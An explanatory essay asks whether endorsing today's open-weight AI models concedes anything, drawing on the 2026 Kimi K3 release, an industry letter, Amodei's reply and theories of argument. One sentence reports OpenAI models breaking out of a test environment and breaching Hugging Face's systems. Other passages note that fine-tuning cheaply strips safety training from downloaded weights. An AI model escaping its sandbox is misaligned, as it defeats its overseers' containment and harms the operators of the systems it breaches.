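# Whether endorsing present open-weight AI models is a substantive or an empty concession

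## The dispute over open weights and the position in question

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Meta, Mistral and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI have all released such models. Anthropic sells access to its models and keeps the parameters private, as OpenAI and Google do with their strongest systems. Developers, researchers and governments disagree about whether open release should continue as models grow more capable.

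Safety advocates, meaning here people and organisations who seek limits on AI because they fear a catastrophe, disagree about open weights. Many take a middle position, supporting open release for models that lack dangerous capabilities and favouring restrictions for models that have them. Critics think this conditional endorsement concedes nothing, because the dispute was always about future systems. Defenders think it obliges the endorser to judge each new model by evidence. The endorsement also covers more models with every release, since "present open models" means whatever is already out when somebody speaks.

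### What weights are, and what release does

Weights are the numbers produced by training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the risks of general-purpose AI, defines them as the mathematical parameters a model uses to process inputs and generate outputs. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, and *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) lists the download as 1.56 terabytes. Anyone with the files and the necessary hardware can run the model. The developer may still keep the training data and code private, so "open-weight" is a more exact term than "open-source".

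The launch of Kimi K3 shows the two forms of access in turn. From 16 July, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026), customers could use the model only as a service run by Moonshot, through the company's apps or its API, the channel by which other companies' software sends requests. On 27 July, the company put the full weights on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, as Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3*, recommends a system with 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that run large models. Few people will therefore run it at home, but a company or a government can run it, and so can anyone able to rent the machines.

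Between those two dates, Moonshot could still have retrained the model, blocked a customer or switched the service off. Since 27 July, it has been able to do these things only with its own copy. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy paper on open-weight AI, says that open-weight models come with "no undo button".

Developers who release a model's weights also largely lose the ability to monitor how people use it. A company that runs a service can read requests, look for patterns of misuse and close accounts, but someone who runs a downloaded copy sends the developer nothing. Monitoring a service is still imperfect. PPC Land, a trade publication, describes a footnote in which Anthropic admits that it often spots accounts engaged in large-scale distillation (training another model on its models' outputs) only after they have collected a good deal of output.

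Some of the safeguards that stop a commercial chatbot from helping with a weapon are filters around the model that check requests and answers, and anyone who runs a downloaded copy can leave them out. The rest are in the weights, because the developer trained the model to refuse. Further training can reverse that, and UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, warns that people can do it quickly and cheaply. Safety tests therefore have to account for retraining, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists among its priorities tests for worst-case misuse, in which testers deliberately retrain the model for harm before its release. There are still few tools for making open models safer. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) set out 16 unsolved technical problems in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* and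 found little research on safety tooling specific to such models.

The benefits come from the same freedom. Researchers can study and alter an open model in ways that no company allows with a closed one, and users can run it for work that a company's rules would block. Hugging Face benefited from this in July 2026, after OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and breached its systems. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, commercial closed models refused on security grounds to analyse the logs of the attack, so Hugging Face analysed them with open models on its own machines.

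*Beyond the Binary* acknowledges that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but says this absence should not be taken as evidence of safety. That seems right for the next, more capable models but too strong for those already in circulation, whose record without catastrophe is some evidence of safety.

### The terms of the argument

A dangerous capability is one that could cause severe harm if anyone could use it, such as the ability to give substantial help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A threshold is the level of capability above which a rule or an advocate would restrict release. Sometimes the threshold uses a stand-in that is easier to measure, such as the computing power used in training.

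The frontier is the set of the most capable models at a given time, open or closed. The open-weight lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its first appearance in an open-weight one. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported in June that Andrew Strait, a senior official at UK AISI, said open models may be only five to seven months behind. If that holds, a capability that worries people in a closed model today will be available for download in about half a year, unless somebody intervenes.

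Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools and models. A chatbot that repeats what is in a textbook has a marginal risk near zero, even if its answers look alarming. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) sets out a procedure for assessing marginal risk, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises in six steps. The analyst specifies the threat, then establishes how large the risk is without open models and what defences already exist. The analyst then gathers evidence of the risk the release would add, estimates how hard that added risk would be to defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions.

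Kapoor and colleagues judged the research of the time insufficient to characterise the marginal risk of open models. Two years later, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with baselines. The choice of baseline also matters, because a closed model may have the same ability as an open one but refuse to use it for a stranger. The open model then adds more risk than a comparison of abilities alone would suggest.

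### Open weights and the concentration of power

Critics charge that AI safety proposals in general concentrate power, and open weights bear on that charge. If only a few firms hold capable models, a hospital, a newspaper, a rival startup or the government of a small country must use AI at those firms' prices and under their rules, and loses it if a firm cuts off access. A downloaded copy removes that dependence, at least for those who can pay for the hardware. Kapoor and colleagues count the distribution of decision-making power among the benefits of open models, and Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, describes the stakes as a choice between living as "free yeomen" and as "corporate serfs". Axios reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, see a danger of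 regulatory capture in the scrutiny of open models, with rules made in the name of safety entrenching the largest companies. A safety advocate can reply to the charge by supporting open release up to some threshold, but the strength of that reply depends on how substantial the support is.

### The letter of 24 July 2026

Kimi K3 intensified the dispute in Washington because its performance was close enough to that of the leading US models to cause alarm. Moonshot wrote that the model still trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall but consistently beat the other models in its tests. UK AISI and its American counterpart CAISI found it behind the leading closed US models on cyber capability. According to The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights*, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology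 Policy, accused Moonshot of having built the model by distilling Fable 5. Thorbecke's *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* recounts that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent declared sanctions "on the table". Reports also spread that officials were considering a crackdown on the Chinese models. PPC Land, summarising reporting by Axios, mentions an earlier proposal for an executive order that would have made any American company hosting a Chinese model vouch for its security and take responsibility for any breach. Administration officials who worried about stifling innovation had blocked it, along with several similar plans.

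The industry pushed back. A coalition of 179 startups and founders wrote to Kratsios and the Commerce Secretary to oppose a ban on foreign models. Then, on 24 July, 25 companies and organisations issued an open letter, which Nvidia published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The first signatories included Microsoft, Meta, Palantir, IBM, Mistral, Hugging Face and Mozilla. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* noted that Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend. By 3 August, Microsoft, which hosts the letter, counted more than 270 signatories, but Anthropic was not among them.

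The text mentions neither Moonshot nor China, as NDTV Profit's *Kimi Effect?* observed. The signatories present open weights as a successor to the open-source software of the 1980s and as a foundation of American leadership. They argue that startups and universities can build on an advanced model without training one from scratch, that competition lowers costs, and that customers keep control of their data and avoid dependence on a single supplier. They ask policymakers to make more computing power available to startups and researchers, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". They also want targeted measures against unlawful extraction from closed models, without sweeping limits on distillation, which they call a widely used technique.

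They concede that open weights "carry real and distinct risks", because developers cannot control the weights after release and modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. But they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They add that many outside researchers can find and repair weaknesses in a model they can inspect. Openness, they write, "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security", and protections should respond to "real and demonstrated harms".

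The word "premature" implies that later restrictions might be justified, which the rest of the letter might not suggest. The signatories give no threshold for when that would be. This may help explain how OpenAI could sign the letter days after Axios had described the company as aligned with Anthropic in warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Financial interests may also help explain the two sides' positions. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, while Anthropic and OpenAI earn their revenue from models that nobody else can run. These interests are a reason to read both sides' documents closely, but they do not show that either side is wrong.

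### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded on 27 July, the day Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3. Critics, including Sacks, had accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. In *Our position on open-weights models*, which Anthropic published, Amodei first replied that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He then wrote that open-weights models "that don't have dangerous capabilities are a public good". He said they cost nothing beyond the computing power needed to run them and are useful to businesses, developers and researchers.

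He bases his case against a ban on two fears. The greater is that an authoritarian government will build models more powerful than those of the United States and use them for military superiority or domestic repression. This danger does not depend on whether the models have open weights, and the worst of them might be one that a state trains in secret. His second fear is that models will be misused for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or will have aims that differ from their developers'. He thinks open weights potentially carry a higher risk here than closed ones, because guardrails are hard to apply, usage is hard to monitor, and nobody can withdraw the weights. But he argues that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not help, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

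Amodei proposes three measures instead. The United States should keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China and act against industrial-scale distillation. The third measure bears most directly on open weights: "All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should go through mandatory safety testing." Developers would have to put a model through tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Amodei speaks well of industry proposals that would entirely exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and academia. He adds that the testing would have to be global to work, so the Chinese government would have to take part. He thinks the tests should show whether open models pose an increased risk and whether developers can reduce it, and that these questions should not be "decided in advance".

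Amodei accepts much of the letter, including its points about access, customer control and, "at least for some use cases", competition. He rejects two of its claims about safety: that developers will necessarily find safeguards easier to build if weights are open, and that defenders necessarily gain more than attackers when a capability is available to everyone. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely. His example is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case.

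Both claims are somewhat stronger than what the signatories wrote. "Necessarily" is Amodei's word, and the letter's central sentences on safety contain "may". The remaining disagreement is about what to do under uncertainty. The signatories would wait for demonstrated harm before restricting anything, while Amodei would require a test before release.

Amodei's post names the fields in which a capability could be dangerous but sets no threshold for any of them. Its main text does not define "sufficiently capable" or specify what should happen to an open-weight model that fails its test, and Alexander, for one, called the wording "ambiguous". By his own account, Amodei had held these positions for years and had never wanted a ban, so the post records no change of mind. Still, he told readers who suspected him of wanting to get rid of open models that some open models are good for everyone,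 and that tests should settle how risky the others are. The question is what, if anything, that reply conceded.

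## What makes a concession substantive or empty

Conceding in an argument means accepting a claim, while conceding in a negotiation means giving something up. Prakken, in *Models of Persuasion Dialogue*, separates persuasion, in which the parties try to resolve a difference of opinion, from negotiation, in which they try to resolve a conflict of interest by reaching a deal. Walton (1993), in *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies*, describes a concession in negotiation as a sacrifice of goods or services, made in the hope that the other side will sacrifice something comparable. For example, a seller who takes 200 euros off the price of a car has conceded money without admitting that the car is worth any less.

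The dispute over open weights is both an argument about how dangerous certain models are and a negotiation over rules from which some of the parties stand to profit. When an advocate says that present open models are fine, one listener may hear an admission about risk and another an offer about regulation, and they will judge the statement by different standards.

Some concessions are little more than wording. ICAR's *Concession*, an entry in an online dictionary of argumentation, distinguishes negotiated concessions, in which an arguer lowers a demand or yields a contested subpoint, from linguistic ones of the form "certainly C, but A". In its example, a speaker admits that social relations in a company are extremely tense but insists that the restructuring must continue. The speaker acknowledges an argument but refuses to draw any conclusion from it. According to the entry, listeners still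 tend to credit such a speaker with a real concession, and the form is not always lip service. "Open models have been good for science, but we need limits" has this form, which alone does not show whether the speaker has conceded anything.

Four tests help show whether a concession is substantive: whether the other side disputed the point, whether the speaker gives up something he or she values, whether the other side can later draw conclusions from it that the speaker must accept, and whether it differs from what the speaker held before. People often do not distinguish between these tests, so a critic who has shown that a concession fails one of them may think it entirely empty.

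### Dispute and movement

Suppose a father forbids his daughter to stay out past eleven on Saturday, and they quarrel about it. He then learns that she will be away all weekend and withdraws the rule. This meets the tests of dispute and movement, but he gives up nothing by changing his position. Now suppose a man has said for years that he will pay half the price of a new garden fence, and he repeats the offer after a storm destroys the old one. The offer will cost him money and his neighbour can hold him to it, but he has not changed his position.

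Whether a point is in dispute depends on the audience. Someone who says "Present open models are fine" concedes nothing to a startup founder who has never met anyone who wanted to restrict them, but takes a side when speaking to a safety advocate who wants to restrict them.

A change of position matters mainly as evidence about the speaker, because someone who changes position after hearing an argument has shown that arguments can persuade them. It would be odd to fault someone who was right from the start for not changing. Listeners can also assume that a speaker has changed position when they are only surprised by what the speaker thinks. That is a risk with Amodei's July 2026 post, since by his own account he had never wanted a ban.

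### Cost, and concessions that negotiators feign

A new employee and her employer are negotiating her salary and where she will work. Both prefer Lyon, but only she knows that they agree. She tells him she wants Paris, lets him argue with her for a while, and then accepts Lyon in return for another 3,000 euros a year, even though she has given up nothing.

O'Connor and Carnevale (1997), in *A nasty but effective negotiation strategy*, studied this manoeuvre in the laboratory, using a simulated negotiation that included an issue on which both parties wanted the same outcome. Participants misrepresented their interest in that issue in 28% of their negotiations, and those who did so tended to get good results. The best predictor of a good result was how high negotiators had aimed, rather than how accurately they had read the other side. The strategy took two forms. Some participants actively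 misstated what they wanted, like the employee who talks of Paris. Others kept quiet when the other person made a favourable offer. The employee would have done this if the employer had proposed Lyon first, as though it were a sacrifice for her, and she had hidden her relief. Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, in *Artful Paltering*, add that people can also mislead with true statements. The employee might mention, truthfully, that her sister lives in Paris.

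A laboratory simulation shows that a fair number of people will feign a concession when they have the chance, and that the other party may well end up worse off, but it cannot show how often this happens in public policy debates. Endorsing present open models would be a feigned concession if the speaker never wanted to restrict them, let others believe that he did, and now offers his acceptance as a reason for them to accept limits on stronger models. An advocate who says openly that he never wanted to restrict present models may be giving up nothing, but he is not feigning a concession.

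Outsiders also have trouble measuring how much a speaker gives up, because that depends on what the speaker values. A safety advocate who suspects even the present models do some harm gives up a little safety by accepting them. A company that sells access to a closed model may give up some revenue. A professor who uses open models in her laboratory every day gives up nothing, though she may endorse them in the same words as the other two.

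### Commitment

A concession can bind the person who made it even if they gave up nothing by making it, and even if they were dishonest. The employee who pretended to prefer Paris, for example, has still agreed to work in Lyon. Philosophers who study argument have explained in some detail how concessions bind people.

Hamblin (1970), in *Fallacies*, devoted a chapter to formal dialogues, in which players argue by set rules. Walton (2011), in *Burden of Proof in a Modified Hamblin Dialogue System*, describes the best known of them. Two players, White and Black, take turns making statements, asking questions, demanding reasons or withdrawing what they have said. Each player has a commitment store, a record of the statements that the player has to stand by, and every move adds something to the record or removes something from it. In Hamblin's definition, speakers are committed to whatever they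 state, whatever they agree to when somebody else states it, and whatever clearly follows from these. Players need not believe what they are committed to.

Walton and Krabbe's *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995) built on this system, and Krabbe's *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion* (1999) summarises and extends its treatment of concessions. A speaker who asserts a statement has the burden of proof and must defend it if challenged, whereas a speaker who merely concedes it only agrees to let the other side use it in an argument. In one of Krabbe's examples, Peter claims that the fine skating weather is holding, and Olga asks why. He asks whether she would agree that the almanac is right, and she says yes. It would be a mistake for Peter to ask her why she thinks so, because she never asserted it, but he may use it in his argument. If he can add that the almanac forecasts more fine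 weather, Olga has granted everything his argument needs, and she must either accept the conclusion or take back one of the premises.

Nobody had disputed the almanac before Peter asked, and Olga may never have thought about it. Her answer didn't settle a dispute or change her position, and it probably required no sacrifice, but it may still lose her the argument. The objection that nobody was contesting a point is therefore weaker than it sounds. In court, too, a fact that both lawyers accept without discussion can decide the case.

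Olga could change her mind about the almanac. Players in Hamblin's game can withdraw commitments repeatedly, and Krabbe warns that if people could take back any concession at will and without consequences, concessions would become "practically meaningless". He sorts concessions by how hard they are to retract. A person can withdraw a free concession without explanation, at least in an easygoing discussion. A presumption stands until the person who wants to drop it gives a good reason against it. A fixed concession holds for the whole discussion, and anyone who abandons it has in effect left the discussion. Retracting a concession may also force other retractions. If Olga has used the almanac in an argument of her own, she cannot keep relying on it there after withdrawing it as a concession to Peter.

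These categories apply fairly directly to an endorsement of open models. A speaker who offers the endorsement as a free concession can withdraw it after a change of mind, while one who offers it as a presumption must explain what has changed before opposing anything it covers. Most people who endorse open models do not say which they mean, and their listeners are likely to assume whichever suits them.

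A person can have commitments they never state during an argument. Walton and Krabbe call these the dark side of a commitment store, and opponents have to infer them from what the person has said or done elsewhere. Walton's 1993 paper gives the example of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that proposed a large expansion of national health care. Critics replied that real conservatives should oppose more government bureaucracy where private firms could provide the service. Walton thought the presumption behind that criticism was strong enough to oblige the Foundation to answer, though it might have had a good answer. Safety advocates face the same kind of questioning when an opponent compares what they say about open models now with what they said about earlier ones.

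Buchanan and Schiller point out that nobody can reasonably hold speakers accountable for everything that follows from their words. A guest who says the soup is fine has not promised to like the next soup. Similarly, a critic who claims that an advocate has accepted all future open models by accepting the present ones needs to find a further statement that connects the two.

### Words without a penalty

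The rules of a formal dialogue can penalize a speaker for taking a statement back, but public debate has no referee to enforce such rules. Economists call statements that carry no penalty "cheap talk". *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) defines it as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication". Farrell considers firms that might enter a market with room for only one. Each wants to be the one that enters, but they lose if they enter together. Talking beforehand helps them avoid this some of the time, but it cannot fully coordinate them if their interests conflict even slightly.

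Cheap talk is not necessarily worthless. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) criticises both economists who assume that communication generally leads to efficient results and those who assume that nobody should ever believe talk because it is cheap. *Cheap talk and strategic communication* (Heller, 2026) explains the standard model, which Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982. A sender knows something that a receiver does not and sends a message at no cost, and the receiver then acts. The further apart their preferences are, the more information is lost.

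Suppose a model's danger is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and that an expert knows the number but a legislator does not. The legislator wants restrictions exactly as strict as the danger warrants. The expert wants them stricter by 0.1, and the legislator knows this. If the expert reported a precise figure, she would be tempted to exaggerate, and the legislator would discount what she said. She can still be credible if she uses two vaguer messages, calling the danger "low" when it is under 0.3 and "high" when it is over. The legislator then responds with the average for each range, 0.15 or 0.65. When the danger is exactly 0.3, the expert wants a strictness of 0.4, which is equally far from both responses. She does better with "low" when the danger is below 0.3 and with "high" when it is above, so she has no reason to lie. In general, the boundary between the two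 messages is 1/2 − 2b, where b is the expert's bias. When b reaches 0.25, the boundary reaches zero and the legislator can learn nothing from her.

With a bias of 0.1, a legislator who hears "low" can place the danger within a range of 0.3, while one who hears "high" can place it only within a range of 0.7. Reassurance from someone known to lean toward caution is therefore more precise than a warning from the same person. A safety advocate who calls the present open models fine has supplied some evidence about those models, even if the advocate gave up nothing by saying so and never thought otherwise. This assumes that listeners know which way the advocate leans and roughly how far. The evidence also covers only models that are already out, so a listener who wants to know what the advocate will do about the next one needs some other reason to trust the statement.

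One such reason is that people can quote a public endorsement later, and an advocate who goes back on it may lose credibility. How much they lose depends on the excuses available. *Minds that speak form commitments and community* sets out the philosopher Philip Pettit's observation that people who merely report their beliefs can usually save their reputation by explaining that the evidence was misleading, or that things have changed since they looked. Because others have to accept such excuses, the reports become "cheap and unconvincing". An advocate who endorsed one month's open models and opposes a release the next month can always say that things have changed, and this will be true, because the new model is a different model. The excuse is harder to use if the advocate said in advance which changes would matter.

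### Two advocates who say the same thing

Imagine two safety advocates, Carol and Dave, who both sincerely say, "Today's open models are fine." Carol judges models only by their strength, and would oppose the release of any open-weight model stronger than the strongest one now available. Dave would oppose a release only if somebody had shown that the model's marginal risk is serious. If nobody has shown this of any model now in circulation, Carol and Dave would agree about every existing open model.

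Their answers about the next release depend on what it is like.

| The next open-weight release | Carol | Dave |
|---|---|---|
| No stronger than today's best; testers find no serious added risk | Accepts | Accepts |
| Stronger; testers find no serious added risk | Opposes | Accepts |
| Stronger; the tests are inconclusive | Opposes | Accepts |
| Stronger; testers show serious added risk | Opposes | Opposes |
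| No stronger overall, but specialised in biology; testers show serious added risk | Accepts | Opposes |

Dave is more permissive than Carol about most stronger models, but he would oppose the specialised biology model, which Carol's rule allows. If researchers showed that an already released model adds serious risk, he would have to stop calling it fine, but Carol would not. His answer to the inconclusive case follows from where he puts the burden of proof. An advocate who wanted evidence of safety before each release would agree with Carol about that case and with Dave about the stronger model that passed its tests.

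Whether anyone disagreed with the statement does not distinguish Carol from Dave, because they said the same thing to the same journalist. Whether they changed their minds does not distinguish them either. Carol may have held her view for ten years and Dave may have come to his last week, or the other way round, and neither history would show which rule each of them now follows.

Dave's and Carol's commitments do differ, but only once they give reasons for what they said. Suppose an open-weight advocate asks each of them why today's models are fine. Dave answers that nobody has shown that they add serious risk. That is a reason only if he also holds that a developer may release any model that nobody has shown to add serious risk, so he has granted that general premise. When a stronger model arrives and testers find no serious added risk, the advocate can combine that finding with the premise,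 as Peter did with the almanac, and Dave must accept the release or publicly withdraw the premise. Carol answers that today's models are no stronger than what is already out, which implies nothing about a stronger model. Krabbe's rules also allow either of them to treat the remark as a mere concession and decline to give a reason, in which case the advocate learns nothing.

He might try to move Carol by small steps, arguing that each new model is barely stronger than the last, so she cannot consistently accept one and reject the next. Walton treats this as a form of slippery slope argument and thinks its fairness depends on what the other person has accepted. Carol never accepted that small differences do not matter, and she can reply that they add up. She has more trouble with the word "today's". If a developer releases the stronger model over her objections, it becomes one of today's models.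 She can then either repeat her sentence and let her limit rise with every release she failed to stop, or fix a date and say that the models available then were fine. Dave can keep using the sentence until someone shows serious added risk.

How much someone gives up by making a concession is a less reliable guide to whether it is substantive. At the time of the interview, neither of them gives up anything by accepting models that they are content to see in circulation. If Dave has stated his rule, he gives up the freedom to oppose a stronger model on suspicion alone. That is a real loss if the next model makes him uneasy and he cannot show why. If he never feels uneasy without evidence, he loses nothing by following the rule, but it binds him just as much.

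Carol and Dave would both have said the same sentence, so hearing it should not change the journalist's estimate of which kind of advocate she is talking to. She could ask for a more specific statement, such as a promise to support the next model if testers find no serious added risk. Dave can make that promise honestly, but Carol could make it too if she wanted to seem reasonable and expected nobody to hold her to it. The promise is therefore informative only to the extent that breaking it would harm the person who made it.

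The journalist could also compare Carol's and Dave's past positions. Many of the open models now in circulation were stronger than anything available before them. If Carol has always followed her present rule, she opposed each of those models when it was new and later came to call it fine. Dave opposed none of them. The comparison would mislead the journalist only if one of the two had adopted their present rule recently.

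## The argument that the endorsement gives up nothing

In August 2026, Scott Alexander noted in Astral Codex Ten that Anthropic supported open-weight models without dangerous capabilities, while the industry expected open models to be dangerously good at hacking within a year. As far as he could tell, Anthropic had not addressed this, except by leaving readers to draw the obvious conclusion. He did not state that conclusion, but presumably it is that Anthropic will withdraw its support once open models become that good at hacking. If that happens within a year, the endorsement does not look like much of a concession.

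Alexander called the wording ambiguous, which is a milder complaint than calling it empty. But anyone who wants to make the harsher complaint can build it from his remark, in four premises:

1. A concession must yield something that is in dispute.
2. The dispute over open weights concerns systems above the threshold of dangerous capability.
3. Present open models lie below that threshold.
4. Accepting models below the threshold yields nothing about systems above it.

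If all four premises are true, someone who endorses present open models has conceded nothing. The argument needs premise 4 because people sometimes accept an undisputed point and then find that it commits them on a disputed one.

### Who makes the charge

Prominent defenders of open weights rarely put the charge in these terms. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects AI, a newsletter on open models, comes closest. Two weeks before Amodei's post, he argued in *6 months to live for open models* (Lambert, 2026) that Anthropic's campaign against distillation amounted to asking for a ban on nearly all Chinese open models in the United States. He reasoned that products built on open models depend on those models continuing to improve. For example, a startup that builds a tool for lawyers on an open model expects to switch to a better model next year. If it can keep the present model but never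 get a newer one, its tool will fall behind rivals built on closed models, and permission to use the present model will soon be worth very little.

Lambert also predicted that the government would most likely limit open models by banning or indefinitely delaying any that was clearly stronger than GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or the Chinese open model GLM-5.2. He expected a model to cross that line within six months. An official who drew the line there could truthfully say he had nothing against any open model already released. Carol, the imaginary advocate who opposes anything stronger than today's best open model, would draw it in much the same place.

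Other critics supply parts of the argument without drawing its conclusion. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, holds that access to the strongest models is what matters. The programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who blogs as antirez, considers open models the mildest of AI's risks, partly because a single disloyal employee could leak a closed model. The signatories of July's open letter ask policymakers to keep "the frontier plural", a request about the strongest systems. They do not discuss the value of anyone's support for weaker ones.

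Listeners may also take the endorsement to concede less than it did. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Amodei had called less capable open models a public good. His own phrase was about models without dangerous capabilities, which can still be strong. A developer might, as antirez suggests, leave certain branches of science out of the training data and still produce a model that is useful for much else. An endorsement of only weak models would apply to open-weight developers only while they stay behind, but one that covers any model without certain specific abilities could extend to a model as good at law or mathematics as any in the world. The Axios reading has some basis, though, because Amodei also spoke well of proposals to exempt less capable models from testing.

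### Does a concession need a dispute?

Strictly speaking, a concession need not yield anything in dispute. Nobody had disputed the almanac when Olga agreed that it was right, yet her agreement could still lose her the argument about the skating weather. A critic of the endorsement can reply that this was only because the almanac forecast more fine weather, which was what Peter wanted to prove. If it had contained only recipes, her agreement would not have helped him. The premise should then be that a concession must either yield a disputed point or help the other side prove one. That version is hard to fault, but it makes the argument depend heavily on whether accepting weak models implies anything about strong ones.

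According to Alexander, most AI safety organisations have stayed quietly neutral on open weights, and he knows of none that has made opposing them the main focus of its activism. A few have proposed policies that would make open-weight AI impossible, but they describe this as collateral damage. If he is right, open-weight advocates will often be getting endorsements from safety advocates who never opposed open weights.

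### Is the dispute only about stronger systems?

In his August reply to Amodei, David Sacks wrote that Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, while he and his allies think it is too powerful to centralise (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Both positions are about frontier AI and have little to do with a model that is two years old.

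The events of July 2026 count against the premise. Officials were considering whether to stop American companies from using Chinese open models, including models already in use. According to Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI*, the startups that wrote to Washington were defending models they already built on. They would have had little reason to write if everyone accepted those models. When Amodei wrote that a ban would not help, he took a side in an ongoing dispute about present models. That side was also worse for Anthropic's sales, since he admitted that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition.

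The critic can answer that this dispute was about where the models came from and how their makers had trained them. A ban on Chinese models would have covered harmless Chinese models but not dangerous American ones. The administration officials considering the ban were worried about China, and Amodei opposed it on the grounds that bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. That reason would apply equally to a dangerous Chinese model. So Amodei did give the open-weight side something it wanted by rejecting the ban, but he could have rejected it without praising harmless models.

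Rules meant for strong models can also apply to weaker ones. Lambert quotes press coverage of a meeting on 9 June about the government's new programme for AI models. According to that coverage, a representative of Reflection AI, an American developer of open models, asked for exemptions based on the models' capabilities. Reflection had not yet released a public model. A company has little reason to request an exemption that everyone already grants, so the treatment of less capable open models was still unsettled in Washington. Some earlier proposals from safety advocates also covered models that already existed. The premise is therefore roughly true of the dispute between Sacks and Amodei, but not of everything that open-weight developers had reason to fear.

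### Are present open models below the threshold?

This premise is hard to check because few people have said where the threshold is. In biology, antirez believes that open models are not yet that dangerous, though he adds that language models in general are near the limit. In hacking, the premise may not stay true for long. Alexander thinks that AI systems are already very good at hacking, perhaps better than people, and that the best open model is about six months behind the closed frontier. He says the gap has been about the same for several years, and UK AISI's estimate is similar. If they are right, open models should have the worrying abilities within a year, and possibly well before. Lambert, who opposes a ban, also called it inevitable that an open model would soon match Mythos, an Anthropic model known for its cybersecurity abilities.

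Suppose an open model with dangerous hacking abilities comes out in January. An advocate who said "present open models are fine", and still stands by that statement, now accepts a dangerous model, which is a substantial concession. If the advocate had instead said that models without dangerous capabilities are fine, they could oppose the new model without retracting anything.

The conditional wording Amodei used does not, strictly speaking, endorse even the models that were out when he wrote. The main text of the post that Anthropic published names no model that meets his condition, so readers cannot learn from it whether he considers Kimi K3 harmless. He might fairly answer that he wants tests to settle such questions and that announcing the result beforehand would have been odd, but open-weight developers were still left without an example of a model he accepts.

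### Does accepting weak models imply anything about strong ones?

An advocate who accepts a model because it lacks dangerous capabilities has a reason that cannot extend to a system above the threshold. Similarly, a town council that lets residents keep bees because they are harmless has not taken a position on tigers, and its reason does not apply to them.

One objection is that it may be unclear which side of the threshold a new model is on. An advocate who accepted earlier models for lack of evidence that they were dangerous, as Dave did, may be obliged to treat the next one the same way. The critic can grant this and reply that it applies only to borderline models. The endorser can still say anything about a system that everybody agrees is dangerous.

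People who endorse today's open-weight models seem to give up even less if they need open models for their own work, or if weak models do little to reduce the concentration of power that worries many open-weight advocates.

### What safety researchers get from open models

The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who worries mainly that AI systems will escape human control, argued in 2025 that open weights help safety research outside the AI companies. Researchers can retrain a downloaded model however they like, work with a version that does not refuse requests, and study what happens inside it while it runs. He also thought open models make the public more aware of what AI can do. *Thoughts on open source AI*, an essay from late 2023, similarly calls the release of Meta's model Llama 2 good for the world and for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people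 intend. The list of signatories that Microsoft hosts includes EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models.

If these researchers would lose their tools under a ban, safety advocates who accept present open models may simply be looking after their own field. How much they would lose is disputed. One reader answered Greenblatt that safety researchers had barely used the full versions of V3 and R1, two large open models from DeepSeek, and had mostly used much smaller ones with 8 or 32 billion parameters. On this view, the field could keep most of the benefit if developers released only their best small models, which will reach dangerous levels later than the large ones. Developers could also remove virology from a small model's training data at less commercial cost, since customers who care about such things use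 the large model anyway. Others expected large open models to become more useful to researchers as the tools for handling them improved, and pointed out that people were already using a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama.

The size of Kimi K3 gives the sceptical reader some support. Latent Space's *Much ado about Open Weights* (2026) collected reactions from online forums, where the owner of a computer with 512 gigabytes of memory said Kimi K3 was the first open frontier model he could not run. Commenters put the most useful size for hobbyists, researchers and small businesses at roughly 30 to 120 billion parameters. Forum posts are better evidence of what enthusiasts want than of what safety researchers use, and a research group with a grant can rent the hardware to run Kimi K3.

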